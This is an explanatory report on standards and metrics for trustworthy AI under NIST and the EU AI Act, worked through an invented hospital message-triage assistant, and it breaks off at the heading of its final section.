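# Metrics and standards for trustworthy AI and their use in monitoring deployed systems

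## What trustworthiness standards are and who writes them

A standard for trustworthy AI is a public document that specifies how to define, measure, manage or report some property of an AI system, such as its safety, accuracy, robustness or fairness. Trustworthiness is the collective name for these properties, and it covers only those that people can check against evidence. It is narrower than "trust", since people can trust a bad system. In the United States, a federal agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), wrote a widely used framework. Internationally and in Europe, expert committees write the standards, within the same organisations that standardise plugs and medical equipment. Most of these documents are voluntary, but some can have legal effect, especially under the European Union's AI Act, the 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to the risk they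 pose.

### Construct, metric, threshold, standard

Suppose a restaurant owner wants to know whether the food in the refrigerator is safe to eat. Food safety is the *construct*, the property one wants to know about but cannot observe directly. The cook instead measures the air temperature on the middle shelf at eight every morning. This reading is the *metric*, a defined rule that turns observations into a number standing for the construct. If the kitchen throws food away when the reading is above 5°C, 5°C is the *threshold*. The *standard* is the written document that contains some or all of this, so that two kitchens work in the same way and an inspector can check either one.

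A measurement can be accurate even when the property it is meant to indicate is absent. A refrigerator can be at 3°C, for example, while the chicken inside is unsafe because it spoiled in the delivery van. A metric's *validity* is how far it supports the conclusion that someone draws from it. Validity is harder to secure for AI systems because there is often no instrument to take the measurement, and people must first agree on what the correct output would have been.

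### The hospital assistant

The examples from here on use an invented hospital that receives 10,000 messages a day from patients. An AI assistant sorts them into urgent and routine and drafts replies. Of these messages, 2%, or 200 a day, are truly urgent, and the hospital's target is for the assistant to catch at least 95% of them. The share of true cases that a system catches is its *sensitivity*. The share of non-cases that it correctly leaves alone is its *specificity*, which is 92% for this assistant. On a day when the assistant just meets its target, the messages divide as follows.

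| | Truly urgent | Truly routine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted as urgent | 190 | 784 | 974 |
| Sorted as routine | 10 | 9,016 | 9,026 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Ten urgent messages a day end up in the routine pile. About four-fifths of the urgent pile is routine, because 8% of the 9,800 routine messages is 784, while 95% of the 200 urgent ones is only 190. The construct is the safety of the patients who write in, sensitivity is one metric for it, and 95% is the threshold. EU law calls the company that put the assistant on the market the *provider* and the hospital that uses it the *deployer*.

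### Four kinds of standard

People use the word "standard" for documents with quite different purposes, and a buyer who confuses them may treat a certificate as evidence of something it doesn't cover.

Terminology standards define terms. In AI the main example is ISO/IEC 22989:2022, on concepts and terminology, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Documents also take definitions from one another. For example, NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 that describes a trustworthy system, takes its definitions of accuracy, reliability, robustness and safety from ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022. Accuracy is defined there as closeness of results to "the true values or the values accepted as being true". The hospital has to use accepted values because no instrument can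 show that a message was urgent. The accepted value is whatever clinicians decided when they read the message.

Measurement standards specify a method, such as where to hang a thermometer and when to read it. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet for people in Luxembourg who follow or take part in standards work, lists ISO/IEC 4213, on measuring the performance of classification and similar tasks, and the ISO/IEC 24029 series, on assessing the robustness of neural networks. Two laboratories that use the same method to test the assistant on the same messages should get the same sensitivity, but the method doesn't determine whether a sensitivity of 95% is good enough.

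Process standards cover the organisation rather than the product, including who is responsible, which records staff keep and what happens after a failure. Examples are ISO/IEC 42001:2023, on AI management systems, and the European standard EN 18286:2026, on quality management. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is evidence about how a company runs its work, but it contains no figure for how many urgent messages the company's product misses.

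Pass-mark standards set the threshold itself, the 5°C, and are scarce in AI. Portail Qualité lists more than forty major standards, published or in preparation, and none of their titles mentions a minimum score for a system. The scarcity is understandable, because a committee that writes for banks, hospitals and car makers at once cannot know how many missed messages a hospital can accept. That depends on what happens to the patients who wrote them. NIST also leaves the choice of metrics and the exact thresholds to human judgment. The hospital therefore chose the 95% itself and has to be able to defend it.

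One document can do several of these jobs. The draft European standard on bias, prEN 18283, has "concepts, measures and requirements" in its title.

### Two lists of what makes a system trustworthy

NIST's framework names seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. The AI Act instead sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which are either parts of products already under safety law, such as medical devices, or systems for uses that the Act lists individually, such as hiring. These requirements are in Articles 9 to 15 of Chapter III. The table pairs the two lists approximately, because neither text follows the other.

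| NIST characteristic | What it means | Nearest requirement in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | The system does its intended job accurately and keeps doing it under the expected conditions | Article 15: accuracy and robustness |
| Safe | Under defined conditions it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment | No article of that name; Article 9, risk management, comes closest |
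| Secure and resilient | It resists attack, withstands unexpected events and, where it must fail, fails gracefully | Article 15: cybersecurity |
| Accountable and transparent | People can obtain information about the system and its outputs, and someone answers for the results | Articles 11, 12 and 13: technical documentation, record-keeping, information for deployers |
| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how the system reached an output and what the output means in context | Article 13, in part |
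| Privacy-enhanced | Its design protects anonymity, confidentiality and people's control over their own data | No article of its own here; separate EU data protection law applies |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Its makers and users look for harmful bias and reduce it | Article 10, data and data governance, in part |
| No separate characteristic | People can supervise the system and step in | Article 14: human oversight |

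The lists overlap most on accuracy, robustness, security and transparency. A provider that measures these well for one purpose can reuse much of the evidence for the other.

They differ first in what they list. NIST's seven characteristics are properties that a system has to a greater or lesser degree. Articles 9 to 12 of the Act mostly set out duties: run a risk management process, govern the data, write the documentation and build in logging. NIST covers such work in the second part of its framework, which groups an organisation's tasks under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Article 9 has more in common with those functions than with any of the seven characteristics.

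The Act makes human oversight a legal requirement in its own right. NIST's chapter includes it as a means to other ends, for instance as the ability to shut down or modify a system that departs from its intended behaviour.

Fairness, by contrast, is a separate characteristic for NIST, while Articles 9 to 15 address it largely through data quality. Improving the data addresses only part of the problem, because NIST identifies three kinds of bias and only one, computational and statistical bias, arises mainly from samples and algorithms. The others are systemic bias, in institutions and their practices, and the cognitive bias of the people who build a system or read its output. NIST adds that a system with balanced predictions across groups may still be inaccessible to people with disabilities. Even if the hospital trained its assistant on a perfectly representative set of messages, patients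 who cannot type might still be unable to use it.

Neither list contains a number. Article 8, which opens the Act's section on *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, requires these systems to comply with the section in light of their intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. This standard is deliberately general, and it changes as the state of the art advances.

An organisation also cannot work through either list one item at a time, because NIST warns that the characteristics can conflict. For example, techniques that protect privacy can lower accuracy when data are sparse. If the hospital strips ages and drug names from messages before the assistant reads them, it protects its patients' privacy but may also remove the detail that made a message urgent. An organisation can measure the size of such a trade-off, but NIST says the measurement cannot determine which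 characteristic should take priority. NIST asks only that whoever decides does so openly and with reasons.

NIST recommends that measures of accuracy include false positive and false negative rates. The hospital's figures show why an overall percentage isn't enough. The assistant sorts 9,206 of 10,000 messages correctly, or about 92%. A program that marked every message routine would score 98% but miss every urgent one.

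### Who writes the standards

**NIST** is part of the US Department of Commerce and does research on measurement. It produces voluntary guidelines and supports international standards that are "voluntary and market-driven", according to its *Super intelligence* page. It does not license AI products or fine anyone for ignoring its framework.

US federal documents have used "SI", for "super intelligence", since October 2026. Executive Order 14434, The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), directed federal agencies to use the new term in place of "AI" in everything except statutory documents. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order keeps the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, so the two terms cover the same systems. On 9 December, NIST (2026) therefore released the draft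 successor to the 2023 framework as the "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0".

The NIST centre that deals with the testing of commercial AI systems has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Commerce Department then renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to SSTI, a US organisation that follows science and technology policy. It is now CAISSI, though older assessments still carry the earlier initials. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, the centre helps industry develop voluntary standards, makes voluntary agreements with developers, and evaluates systems for demonstrable national-security risks, such as their use in cyberattacks or chemical weapons. It also represents US interests abroad against regulation that the government considers burdensome, which is relevant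 when the centre takes a position on an international standard.

**ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42** is the AI subcommittee of ISO and IEC's joint technical committee on information technology. As of July 2026, the subcommittee had published 44 standards and was developing 48 more, according to Portail Qualité. Its standards are voluntary and are not specific to any country.

**CEN-CENELEC JTC 21** is the European counterpart of SC 42. It was set up in June 2021 by CEN and CENELEC, which, along with ETSI, are the three standards organisations the EU recognises. By July 2026 it had published 18 documents and had 35 under way. Experts join through their country's standards body. Luxembourg's national commission, for example, gives its 28 delegates access to both JTC 21 and SC 42. European Commission officials attend the meetings as observers and advisers but do not draft.

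The two committees overlap by design. Agreements between the organisations let Europe adopt an international standard in full, and the European Commission prefers to build on international work where it fits the law. But the Commission found that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 did not match the quality management system that the AI Act requires, so it asked for a new European standard, which became EN 18286. A provider with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore cannot assume that it meets the Act's quality management requirement.

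**Sector regulators** write for one industry and can use the powers they already have over it. They usually care more about the consequences of a failure than about the technology behind it. A bank supervisor may worry more about a simple program that can move money than about a sophisticated one that only drafts internal memos. NIST advises developers to align their safety work with existing rules in fields such as transport and healthcare. For the hospital, the existing rules on medical devices and patient care may well matter more than any general AI framework.

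### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

Standards are voluntary when published, but a contract can make them binding. If a hospital writes ISO/IEC 42001 into its purchase agreement, the provider must comply with it. The AI Act can also give a standard legal effect, which changes the provider's position with the authorities as well as with its customer.

A *harmonised standard* is a standard written in response to a request from the European Commission to the European standards organisations. For the AI Act, the request covers ten areas, including risk management, datasets, logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The committee drafts the standard and the organisations publish it. The Commission then compares the text with the Act and, if it is satisfied, cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, along with an annex that maps the law's requirements to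 the standard's clauses.

A standard gains its legal effect, the *presumption of conformity*, only when it is cited. Under Article 40 of the Act, a system that conforms to a cited standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. According to the European Commission, this shifts the burden of proof to an authority that doubts the system, which must show that it falls short. The standard remains voluntary even after citation, but a provider that doesn't follow it must make its own case that the system complies.

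The presumption covers only what the standard covers. Suppose the Commission cites EN 18286 and the assistant's provider follows it fully. The provider gains a presumption about its quality management, but it still has to bring its own evidence about the assistant's accuracy and the ten urgent messages the assistant misses each day.

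## What existing standards ask you to measure

The assistant's provider has to produce evidence of accuracy, and about a dozen published or draft documents describe ways to do it. When reading one, it helps to check whether it defines the property being measured, specifies a method, sets a pass mark, and says what the tester must report. Most define the property and specify a method reasonably well. Hardly any set a pass mark, and people who work with these standards disagree about whether they should.

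Several of the documents are unfinished. Confidentiality rules cover projects still under way, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), so outsiders know many of the drafts only by their titles and published scopes.

### Sorting items into classes

ISO/IEC TS 4213:2022 covers systems that sort items into classes, as the assistant does when it marks a message urgent or routine. "TS" stands for technical specification, which ISO and IEC can publish before there is enough agreement for a full standard. The tester counts right and wrong answers in a table like the hospital's and calculates measures from the counts. The hospital's figures give these results.

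| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of all messages sorted correctly | 9,206 ÷ 10,000 | 92.1% |
| Recall, another name for sensitivity | 190 ÷ 200 | 95% |
| Specificity | 9,016 ÷ 9,800 | 92% |
| Precision: share of the urgent pile that is truly urgent | 190 ÷ 974 | 19.5% |
| F1: the harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.195 × 0.95 ÷ (0.195 + 0.95) | 0.32 |

The specification defines such measures but lets the tester choose among them, and the choice can change which product looks better. If a rival product catches only 150 of the 200 urgent messages but raises just 100 false alarms, its precision is 60%, its recall is 75% and its F1 is 0.67, twice the assistant's score. But it misses 50 urgent messages a day, while the assistant misses 10. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, although the hospital cares more about catching urgent messages than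 avoiding false alarms.

TS 4213 also covers test conditions, such as keeping test data out of the training data and establishing the ground truth (the correct answers used to score the system). Its successor, ISO/IEC 4213, will add regression (predicting a quantity, such as a waiting time), clustering (grouping similar items without fixed classes) and recommendation. In July 2026, Portail Qualité still listed it as under development.

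### Language and images

The assistant also drafts replies. There is no single correct reply to a worried patient, so a table of right and wrong answers is of little use.

ISO/IEC 23282, on evaluation methods for accurate natural language processing, comes closer. ETUC describes its scope as measuring the quality of a system's results to judge whether the system suits its function. The draft defines evaluation methods and gives guidance on selecting, implementing and interpreting them. It also sets requirements for how to apply the metrics and for the technical resources involved. A companion report, ISO/IEC TR 23281, catalogues the language tasks, because different communities use different names for the same task. Both drafts had been approved with comments by February 2026, and 23282 was still in development in July.

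For images, JTC 21 is writing two draft European standards, which carry the prefix "prEN". prEN 18281 covers evaluation methods for accurate computer vision systems, and prEN 18288 is its catalogue of tasks. Both were also in development in July. A newer ISO/IEC project, 26200, will cover the evaluation of large language models, including testing methods and performance criteria, in fields such as healthcare and finance. It had only just been approved in February.

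### Robustness

A system is robust if it keeps performing well when circumstances change. The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks, the kind of program behind most current AI, and distinguishes three ways to test it.

Formal methods, the subject of Part 2, use mathematics to prove that no change to the input within a stated limit can alter the output. An engineer might prove, for example, that an image classifier gives the same answer no matter how the brightness of the pixels varies within 2%. Such proofs are hard to obtain for very large models, and it is hard to state a comparable limit for the ways a patient might reword a message. Statistical methods, the subject of Part 3, instead sample changed inputs and estimate how performance responds. The final ballot on Part 3 ran until 27 April 2026, according to ETUC. Empirical methods rely on trials and on people's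 judgement of the results.

The hospital could run a simple statistical test by adding typing errors of the kind patients make to a day's 200 urgent messages and having the assistant sort them again. If the assistant now catches 176 instead of 190, its sensitivity has fallen from 95% to 88%. The 24029 series helps the hospital design this test but does not specify whether a fall of seven percentage points is tolerable.

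Robustness tests can vary more than spelling. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports on tests of 14 leading models as agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks by taking actions. The agents often coped well with technical faults such as timeouts, but failed when someone rephrased a request without changing its meaning. A robustness test that simulated only server failures would have missed this weakness.

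### Bias

An average can hide a group that a system serves badly. Suppose 160 of the 200 urgent messages come from fluent speakers of the hospital's main language and 40 from other patients. The assistant catches 155 of the first group and 35 of the second. Overall sensitivity is 95%, but it is 97% for fluent speakers and 87.5% for everyone else, whose urgent messages are four times as likely to end up in the routine pile.

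ISO/IEC TS 12791:2024 mainly describes ways to treat unwanted bias in classification and regression after measuring it, such as changing the training data or adjusting the model. An earlier technical report, ISO/IEC TR 24027, describes the measures themselves, including comparisons of error rates between groups, like the one above.

The European draft, prEN 18283, covers bias that neither the provider nor the deployer intended, whether it comes from algorithmic choices or from the data used to develop, train or assess a system. In February the committee was aiming to send the draft to the European Commission by 15 June, before public enquiry, when a draft is open to comments and national votes. CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* described it in mid-2026 as still in development, after a working draft in March.

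Hospitals may eventually have a more specific document, ISO/IEC TS 26312, which was up for a vote as a new project in February. It would cover how healthcare organisations identify and address bias when they buy, introduce and monitor AI systems, including those that patients use directly.

### Quality models and testing

ISO/IEC 25059 organises measurement without supplying a measure of its own. It is a quality model, a structured list of the qualities a system can have. It adapts an existing model for software by adding characteristics that matter for AI, including robustness, transparency and the ability of users to control or intervene in the system. It works best as a checklist. If the hospital's test plan doesn't cover whether a nurse can override the assistant, comparing the plan with the model will reveal the gap, but the model doesn't specify how many overrides should succeed.

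The first edition dates from 2023, and a revision is in development. ISO/IEC members had until 29 April 2026 to vote on a proposed standard, 26582, for assessing whether an AI system's functional correctness meets requirements based on this model. An assessor can do that only if someone has first decided how correct the system must be.

The ISO/IEC 42119 series covers planning and carrying out tests of AI. It builds on ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, the general standards for software testing, which include templates for test plans and reports. In July, Portail Qualité listed the series as under development.

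### Where the European work on accuracy and robustness went

Article 15 of the AI Act requires accuracy and robustness. A European standard on both is in preparation, but its number has changed, and older lists cite the wrong document.

In February 2026 the "AI trustworthiness framework", prEN 18229, had two parts. Part 1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight, and Part 2 covered accuracy and robustness. The *AI trustworthiness framework* entry in the catalogue of the Serbian standards institute (ISS) shows that the comment period for Part 2 closed on 6 January. The working group then reviewed the remaining objections on 28 and 30 January and planned to send the text to the Commission.

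By July the committee had split Part 1 into three, and transparency had become Part 2. Portail Qualité's list for that month has no part on accuracy or robustness. Both reappear in DIN's German catalogue, which now lists accuracy as Part 4 of the *AI trustworthiness framework* and robustness as Part 5, both begun on 4 August 2026.

| Part of prEN 18229 | Subject in February 2026 | Subject in late 2026 | Latest recorded step |
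|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging, transparency, human oversight | Logging | Entered enquiry on 28 May 2026 |
| 2 | Accuracy and robustness | Transparency | German edition of the draft dated January 2027 |
| 3 | None | Human oversight | German enquiry ended on 7 October 2026 |
| 4 | None | Accuracy | Project begun on 4 August 2026 |
| 5 | None | Robustness | Project begun on 4 August 2026 |

The date for Part 1 comes from iTeh's *AI trustworthiness framework* listing, and the date for Part 3 comes from DIN. The title of Part 2 can mislead buyers, because DIN still sells the draft as "Accuracy and robustness" although the abstract describes transparency.

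None of these entries includes a reason for the split, but it has left Parts 4 and 5, the two closest to measurement, furthest behind. They have no recorded enquiry, while the other parts have reached or passed that stage. The committee may well reuse the text it had finished in January. A late October notice on the CEN-CENELEC news page referred to the "final stretch" before publication of the AI Act standards, which looks optimistic for accuracy and robustness.

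According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry, Part 4 is meant to cover terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for accuracy. It isn't specific to any sector, so it is unlikely to contain an accuracy figure for urgent messages in a hospital.

### NIST AI 800-2, practice by practice

NIST instead wrote guidance on how to carry out automated benchmark evaluations well. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and in an automated evaluation software does the scoring. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public draft of NIST AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft is for technical staff at organisations that evaluate language models and agents.

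The January text still appears to be a draft. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the EU, published guidance that builds on it, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). That guidance still linked to the January text, and there is no sign of a final version since.

The draft has nine practices in three groups. The first group concerns what to measure.

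Under Practice 1.1, the evaluator defines the evaluation's objective by deciding why to run the test and what construct it should measure. "How often does the assistant put an urgent message in the routine pile?" is specific enough to guide a test, while "How good is the assistant?" is too vague. The draft also describes measuring worst-case rather than average behaviour as an emerging practice for high-stakes decisions.

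Practice 1.2 is to select benchmarks that meet the objective. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests reading individual test items where possible, as well as the benchmark's description. It also suggests checking whether the questions may have been in the model's training data, which would inflate the score. A public set of medical exam questions might measure the assistant's medical knowledge but contain nothing like a frightened patient's three-line message.

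The second group covers running the test. Under Practice 2.1, the evaluator designs a protocol, the full set of procedures from wording prompts to scoring outputs. NIST's design principles are comparability, external validity (results that carry over to real use), cost control and performance optimisation (finding the settings at which a model does its best). Comparability can conflict with performance optimisation. If the hospital wants to know whether version 2 of the assistant is better than version 1, it should give both the same instructions. It should tune the instructions for each version if it wants to learn the most that each could do. The Network says the scoring rules should be the same in either case.

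Practice 2.2 comes next. At this step in the Network's guidance, which follows the same sequence as the draft, the evaluator writes the evaluation code. Practice 2.3 is to run the evaluation and track the results.

Practice 2.4 is to debug the evaluation, because the test itself can be wrong. Researchers at Princeton University give an example from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. Some of its answer keys contained errors, so an agent that solved a task and was rightly confident looked overconfident. When the researchers removed the faulty items, almost all agents scored better at predicting their own failures.

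The third group covers analysis and reporting. Practice 3.1 is to analyze results statistically, including the uncertainty that arises because a model may answer differently each time and because the test items are only a sample. A companion report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), covers the statistical models in more detail. Practice 3.2 is to share details and data. NIST suggests considering results for individual items alongside the totals, and describes releasing transcripts, the full records of what a system did, as an emerging practice.

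Practice 3.3 is to report qualified claims. "The assistant is 95% accurate" would fail this practice. A better claim would be that version 2 caught 95% of urgent messages in a single-language sample from March, in which two nurses had decided which messages were urgent. The hospital can then see that the claim does not cover patients who write in another language.

Princeton University mainly criticizes NIST's draft for concentrating on capability and giving too little attention to reliability. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks may fail on the same 30% every time, in which case its owner can route those tasks to a person. Or it may fail on different tasks in each run, so the owner can't know in advance which ones to route. These two cases look the same in a single run. The researchers ran each task five times and want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement, whereas the draft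 presents the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They call their evidence preliminary because it comes from a limited set of benchmarks, but their reasoning applies to any system whose answers vary between runs.

### A benchmark that awards grades

Unlike these documents, AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, gives each system a grade. It is a benchmark, not a formal standard. MLCommons released version 1.0 in December 2024, and version 1.1 followed in early 2025 with prompts in French. The details below are from version 1.0.

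The benchmark tests general-purpose chat systems with prompts in twelve hazard categories. Five concern physical harm: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons. Five concern other kinds of harm: non-violent crimes, defamation, hate, privacy and intellectual property. The last two, sexual content and specialised advice (on health or law, for instance), depend on context. MLCommons keeps the prompts for official tests secret so that developers cannot train on them. AI models acting as automated judges decide which responses violate the benchmark's rules.

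Most of the grades depend on how a system compares with a reference system, which MLCommons derived from openly available models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. The right-hand column below uses an invented figure of 4% for the share of prompts to which the reference gives violating responses.

| Grade | Boundary | If the reference violates in 4% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Under 0.1% violating responses | Under 0.1% |
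| Very good | Less than half the reference's rate | Under 2% |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference's rate | 2% to 6% |
| Fair | Between 1.5 and 3 times the reference's rate | 6% to 12% |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference's rate | Over 12% |

Only the top grade has a fixed boundary. "Good" means roughly as safe as the reference, so if MLCommons adopted a better reference, a system could drop from "good" to "fair" without changing. The grade also doesn't measure the hospital's main worry. A model could earn "very good" by refusing to help with weapons and still classify a message about chest pain as routine.

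### The documents side by side

For drafts that are still confidential, the answers below follow the published title or scope.

| Document | Stage in late 2026, or last known | Defines the construct? | Fixes the method? | Sets a pass mark? | Says what to report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | Published 2022; successor in development | Yes, classification performance | Yes, with a choice of measures | No | Yes, results and test conditions |
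| ISO/IEC 24029 | Parts 1 and 2 published; Part 3 in final ballot until April | Yes, robustness of neural networks | Yes, several methods | No | In part |
| ISO/IEC 25059 | Published 2023; revision in development | Yes, a list of qualities | No | No | No |
| ISO/IEC TS 12791 | Published 2024 | Yes, unwanted bias | For treatment more than measurement | No | Not its main subject |
| prEN 18283 | In development | Yes, bias | Measures and requirements | None in its scope | Not public |
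| ISO/IEC 42119 | Series in development | No single construct | Yes, for the testing process | No | Yes, through test documentation |
| prEN 18281 | In development | Accuracy in computer vision | Yes, by its title | Not public | Not public |
| ISO/IEC 23282 | In development | Quality of language results | Yes, with a choice of methods | None in its scope | Not public |
| prEN 18229-4 and 18229-5 | Projects begun in August | Accuracy; robustness | Not public | Not public | Not public |
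| NIST AI 800-2 | First public draft | Leaves it to the evaluator | Practices, not a single test | No | Yes, in detail |
| AILuminate 1.0 | In use since December 2024 | Yes, twelve hazards | Yes | Yes, five grades | Yes, a grade |

### The dispute over pass marks

Some people see the "No" entries in that table as the central weakness of AI standards. If a document sets no minimum, they argue, no system can fail it. The Box Commons, a little-known organisation that favours independent certification of AI agents, argues in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) that certification needs defined pass and fail thresholds because a certifier, unlike a developer, can't accept an ambiguous result. Researchers at Princeton University, who have better evidence, point to aviation, where aircraft systems must meet specific reliability targets before they enter service.

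The complaint is largely true of TS 4213, which protects the buyer from a false figure but not from a bad product. A provider whose assistant caught only 60% of urgent messages could publish that figure and truthfully claim to have followed the specification fully. The provider would breach the specification if it measured the figure improperly, for example by testing on messages from the training data.

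The opposing argument is that no single number can suit every use. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) took roughly this view in 2024. Its *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* says that standards may not be able to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system, and should instead require providers to choose ones that are "demonstrably appropriate and effective". *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) adds technical reasons why AI is hard to standardise, including the randomness in systems' behaviour and their dependence on data.

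At 95% sensitivity, the hospital's assistant misses 3,650 urgent messages a year. A shop whose assistant spots refund requests with the same sensitivity annoys some customers. A single pass mark of 95% would be too lax for the hospital and perhaps needlessly strict for the shop. A program could also score 100% by marking all 10,000 messages as urgent, without sorting any of them for the nurses. A usable pass mark for the hospital needs at least two numbers, one for missed messages and one for false alarms.

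A passing score can also create the wrong kind of confidence, according to a commentary in Corporate Compliance Insights on the TEVV-Athlon, an evaluation framework that NIST (2026) opened for comment in August. An AILuminate grade on a hospital's purchasing form could easily do the same.

Thresholds based on the state of the art need regular revision. The Network warns evaluators about "saturated" benchmarks, on which the best models all score so highly that the results no longer distinguish them, and MLCommons tied most of its grades to a reference system that it can replace. A threshold based on harm can stay in place for years, because the number of missed urgent messages that a hospital can accept does not change when a better model comes out. Article 8 of the AI Act refers to both the system's intended purpose and the state of the art.

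Aviation standards set pass marks that vary with the consequences of a failure, and so depend on how a system is used. They can do this because aviation is one industry with an agreed scale of consequences. General standards have no such scale, but a medical regulator or a professional body could draw one up.

The general standards therefore have a narrower job, but they could still be strict. They can require a provider to state its threshold before testing, justify it by the harm that errors would cause, and report whether the system met it. A provider that gave no justification would fail, even though the standard contained no number. Two assessors may still disagree about whether a justification is good enough. The method also works only if the standard words these steps as requirements, because a document that contains only guidance and recommendations cannot give a presumption of conformity,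 according to the JRC brief. Until Part 4 of prEN 18229 is available, the hospital's safest course is to write its own thresholds for missed messages and false alarms into the contract with the provider.

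## How public consultation changes a draft standard

The hospital can also try to change the standards. NIST and the European committees invite comments on their drafts, and a good comment could lead to a requirement that providers report missed urgent messages. Until NIST hands a text to a standards body, it alone decides what to do with the comments. In Europe, national standards bodies vote on the draft, and most people can reach the committee only through those bodies.

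### NIST's zero drafts

Standards committees usually write their own first drafts, and agreeing on one can take years. In March 2025 NIST began testing another approach, which it calls "zero drafts". NIST writes a thorough draft with help from the public, then offers it to a standards body as a starting point. It hopes to speed up the work and to hear from people who don't normally sit on committees. NIST sets out these steps:

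1. NIST proposes topics and asks the public which should come first, how to define their scope and what existing material to use.
2. For each topic it selects, NIST publishes an outline of the standard it has in mind.
3. After comments on the outline, NIST writes an initial public draft.
4. NIST revises the draft through further rounds of comment.
5. NIST submits the result to a standards body as a proposal for a new project.

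NIST chose two topics for the pilot and adjusted them to limit overlap with existing projects. One is documentation of models and datasets. The other is TEVV (test, evaluation, verification and validation), the US government's term for all the work of checking a system. NIST left two other topics for a possible extension: a map of AI terminology, and technical measures against the risks of synthetic content, such as watermarking.

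The documentation draft is further along than the one on TEVV. NIST released it in July 2026, took comments until 16 September and said the next revision might be the last. TEVV was still at the outline stage on 30 July 2026, more than ten months after comments on the outline closed.

A comment to NIST can secure a change only in the starting text of an international standard. NIST's *Outline* (2025) for TEVV describes a plan to send the finished draft to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in SC 42. If SC 42 accepts the project, its members can rewrite the text, and NIST expects to have no more influence than any other contributor. A hospital that persuades NIST to add a sentence would therefore have to defend it again through its national committee.

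Commenting this early is still useful because the basic concepts can change. NIST asked reviewers whether sections were missing, whether the definitions were consistent and whether any content was not ready for standardisation. The outline treats "testing" as one method of "evaluation" that follows a strictly specified and repeatable procedure. Verification establishes whether a system meets its specification, while validation establishes whether it meets the needs of a particular use.

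The provider verifies the assistant by confirming that it catches 95% of the urgent messages in the test set named in the contract. The hospital validates the assistant by checking that it works for the hospital's own patients and nurses. The assistant could pass verification but fail validation if the test set contains only long, well-written messages and the hospital's patients send short, misspelled ones. Changing the definition of "verification" or "validation" would affect every later clause that uses the term.

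Comparing NIST's texts over time partly shows what has changed. In 2025 NIST proposed leaving specific TEVV methods to an appendix, partly because the field was changing too fast, and invited alternatives. In July 2026 the scope on the project page still excluded a focus on specific methods, so any requests for detailed methods in the main text had not yet changed the plan.

The documentation project appears to have shifted more. Its topic was transparency "among AI actors", meaning the organisations that build, supply and use AI. NIST's July draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, covers documents written for the public. A patient and a hospital's purchasing department need different information, so the intended reader affects which details belong in the templates. NIST credits public input for its choice of topics and the adjustments to them, but does not link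 this shift to particular comments.

### How NIST revises its own frameworks

NIST also revises frameworks that it controls. A recent example outside AI is the Privacy Framework, a voluntary tool for managing risks to personal data. NIST published a draft of version 1.1 in 2025, and NIST (2026) announced the final version on 8 December.

Most respondents asked for more supplementary material, according to Data Governance Signal's *NIST finalises Privacy Framework 1.1*. When the final version appeared, NIST still planned to publish implementation guidance, a guide for small businesses and a mapping to its Cybersecurity Framework. The update also moves the guidelines on using the framework, along with two appendices, to the web. Respondents can therefore get much of what they asked for without new requirements in the framework. A hospital that wants a worked example of counting missed messages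 might do better to request it for a companion guide than to propose a new clause.

The draft SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, which NIST released the next day, is open for comment until 8 February 2027. *AI Risk Management Framework Updated* (gHale, 2026) reports that NIST has kept the overall structure of version 1.0, including the four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and the 72 subcategories, which are the more specific outcomes listed under them. The draft is backward-compatible, and organisations that already use the framework should not need to change their activities much.

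The main changes are to content and ease of use. NIST added a focus on newer kinds of AI, including generative systems and agents. It aligned the four functions more closely with the stages of an AI system's life and clarified the roles that organisations play in managing risk. It also put more emphasis on risk management as a way to gain AI's benefits. These changes matter to the hospital because its assistant sorts messages and generates replies, and a later version might book appointments as an agent.

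Comments from users were only one influence on the draft. gHale reports that NIST drew on more than three years of user feedback and that the update also responds to the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan. That plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the framework. A comment on fairness therefore needs a line-by-line comparison of the two versions, because NIST could rewrite what some subcategories require and still keep the total at 72.

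### The European route

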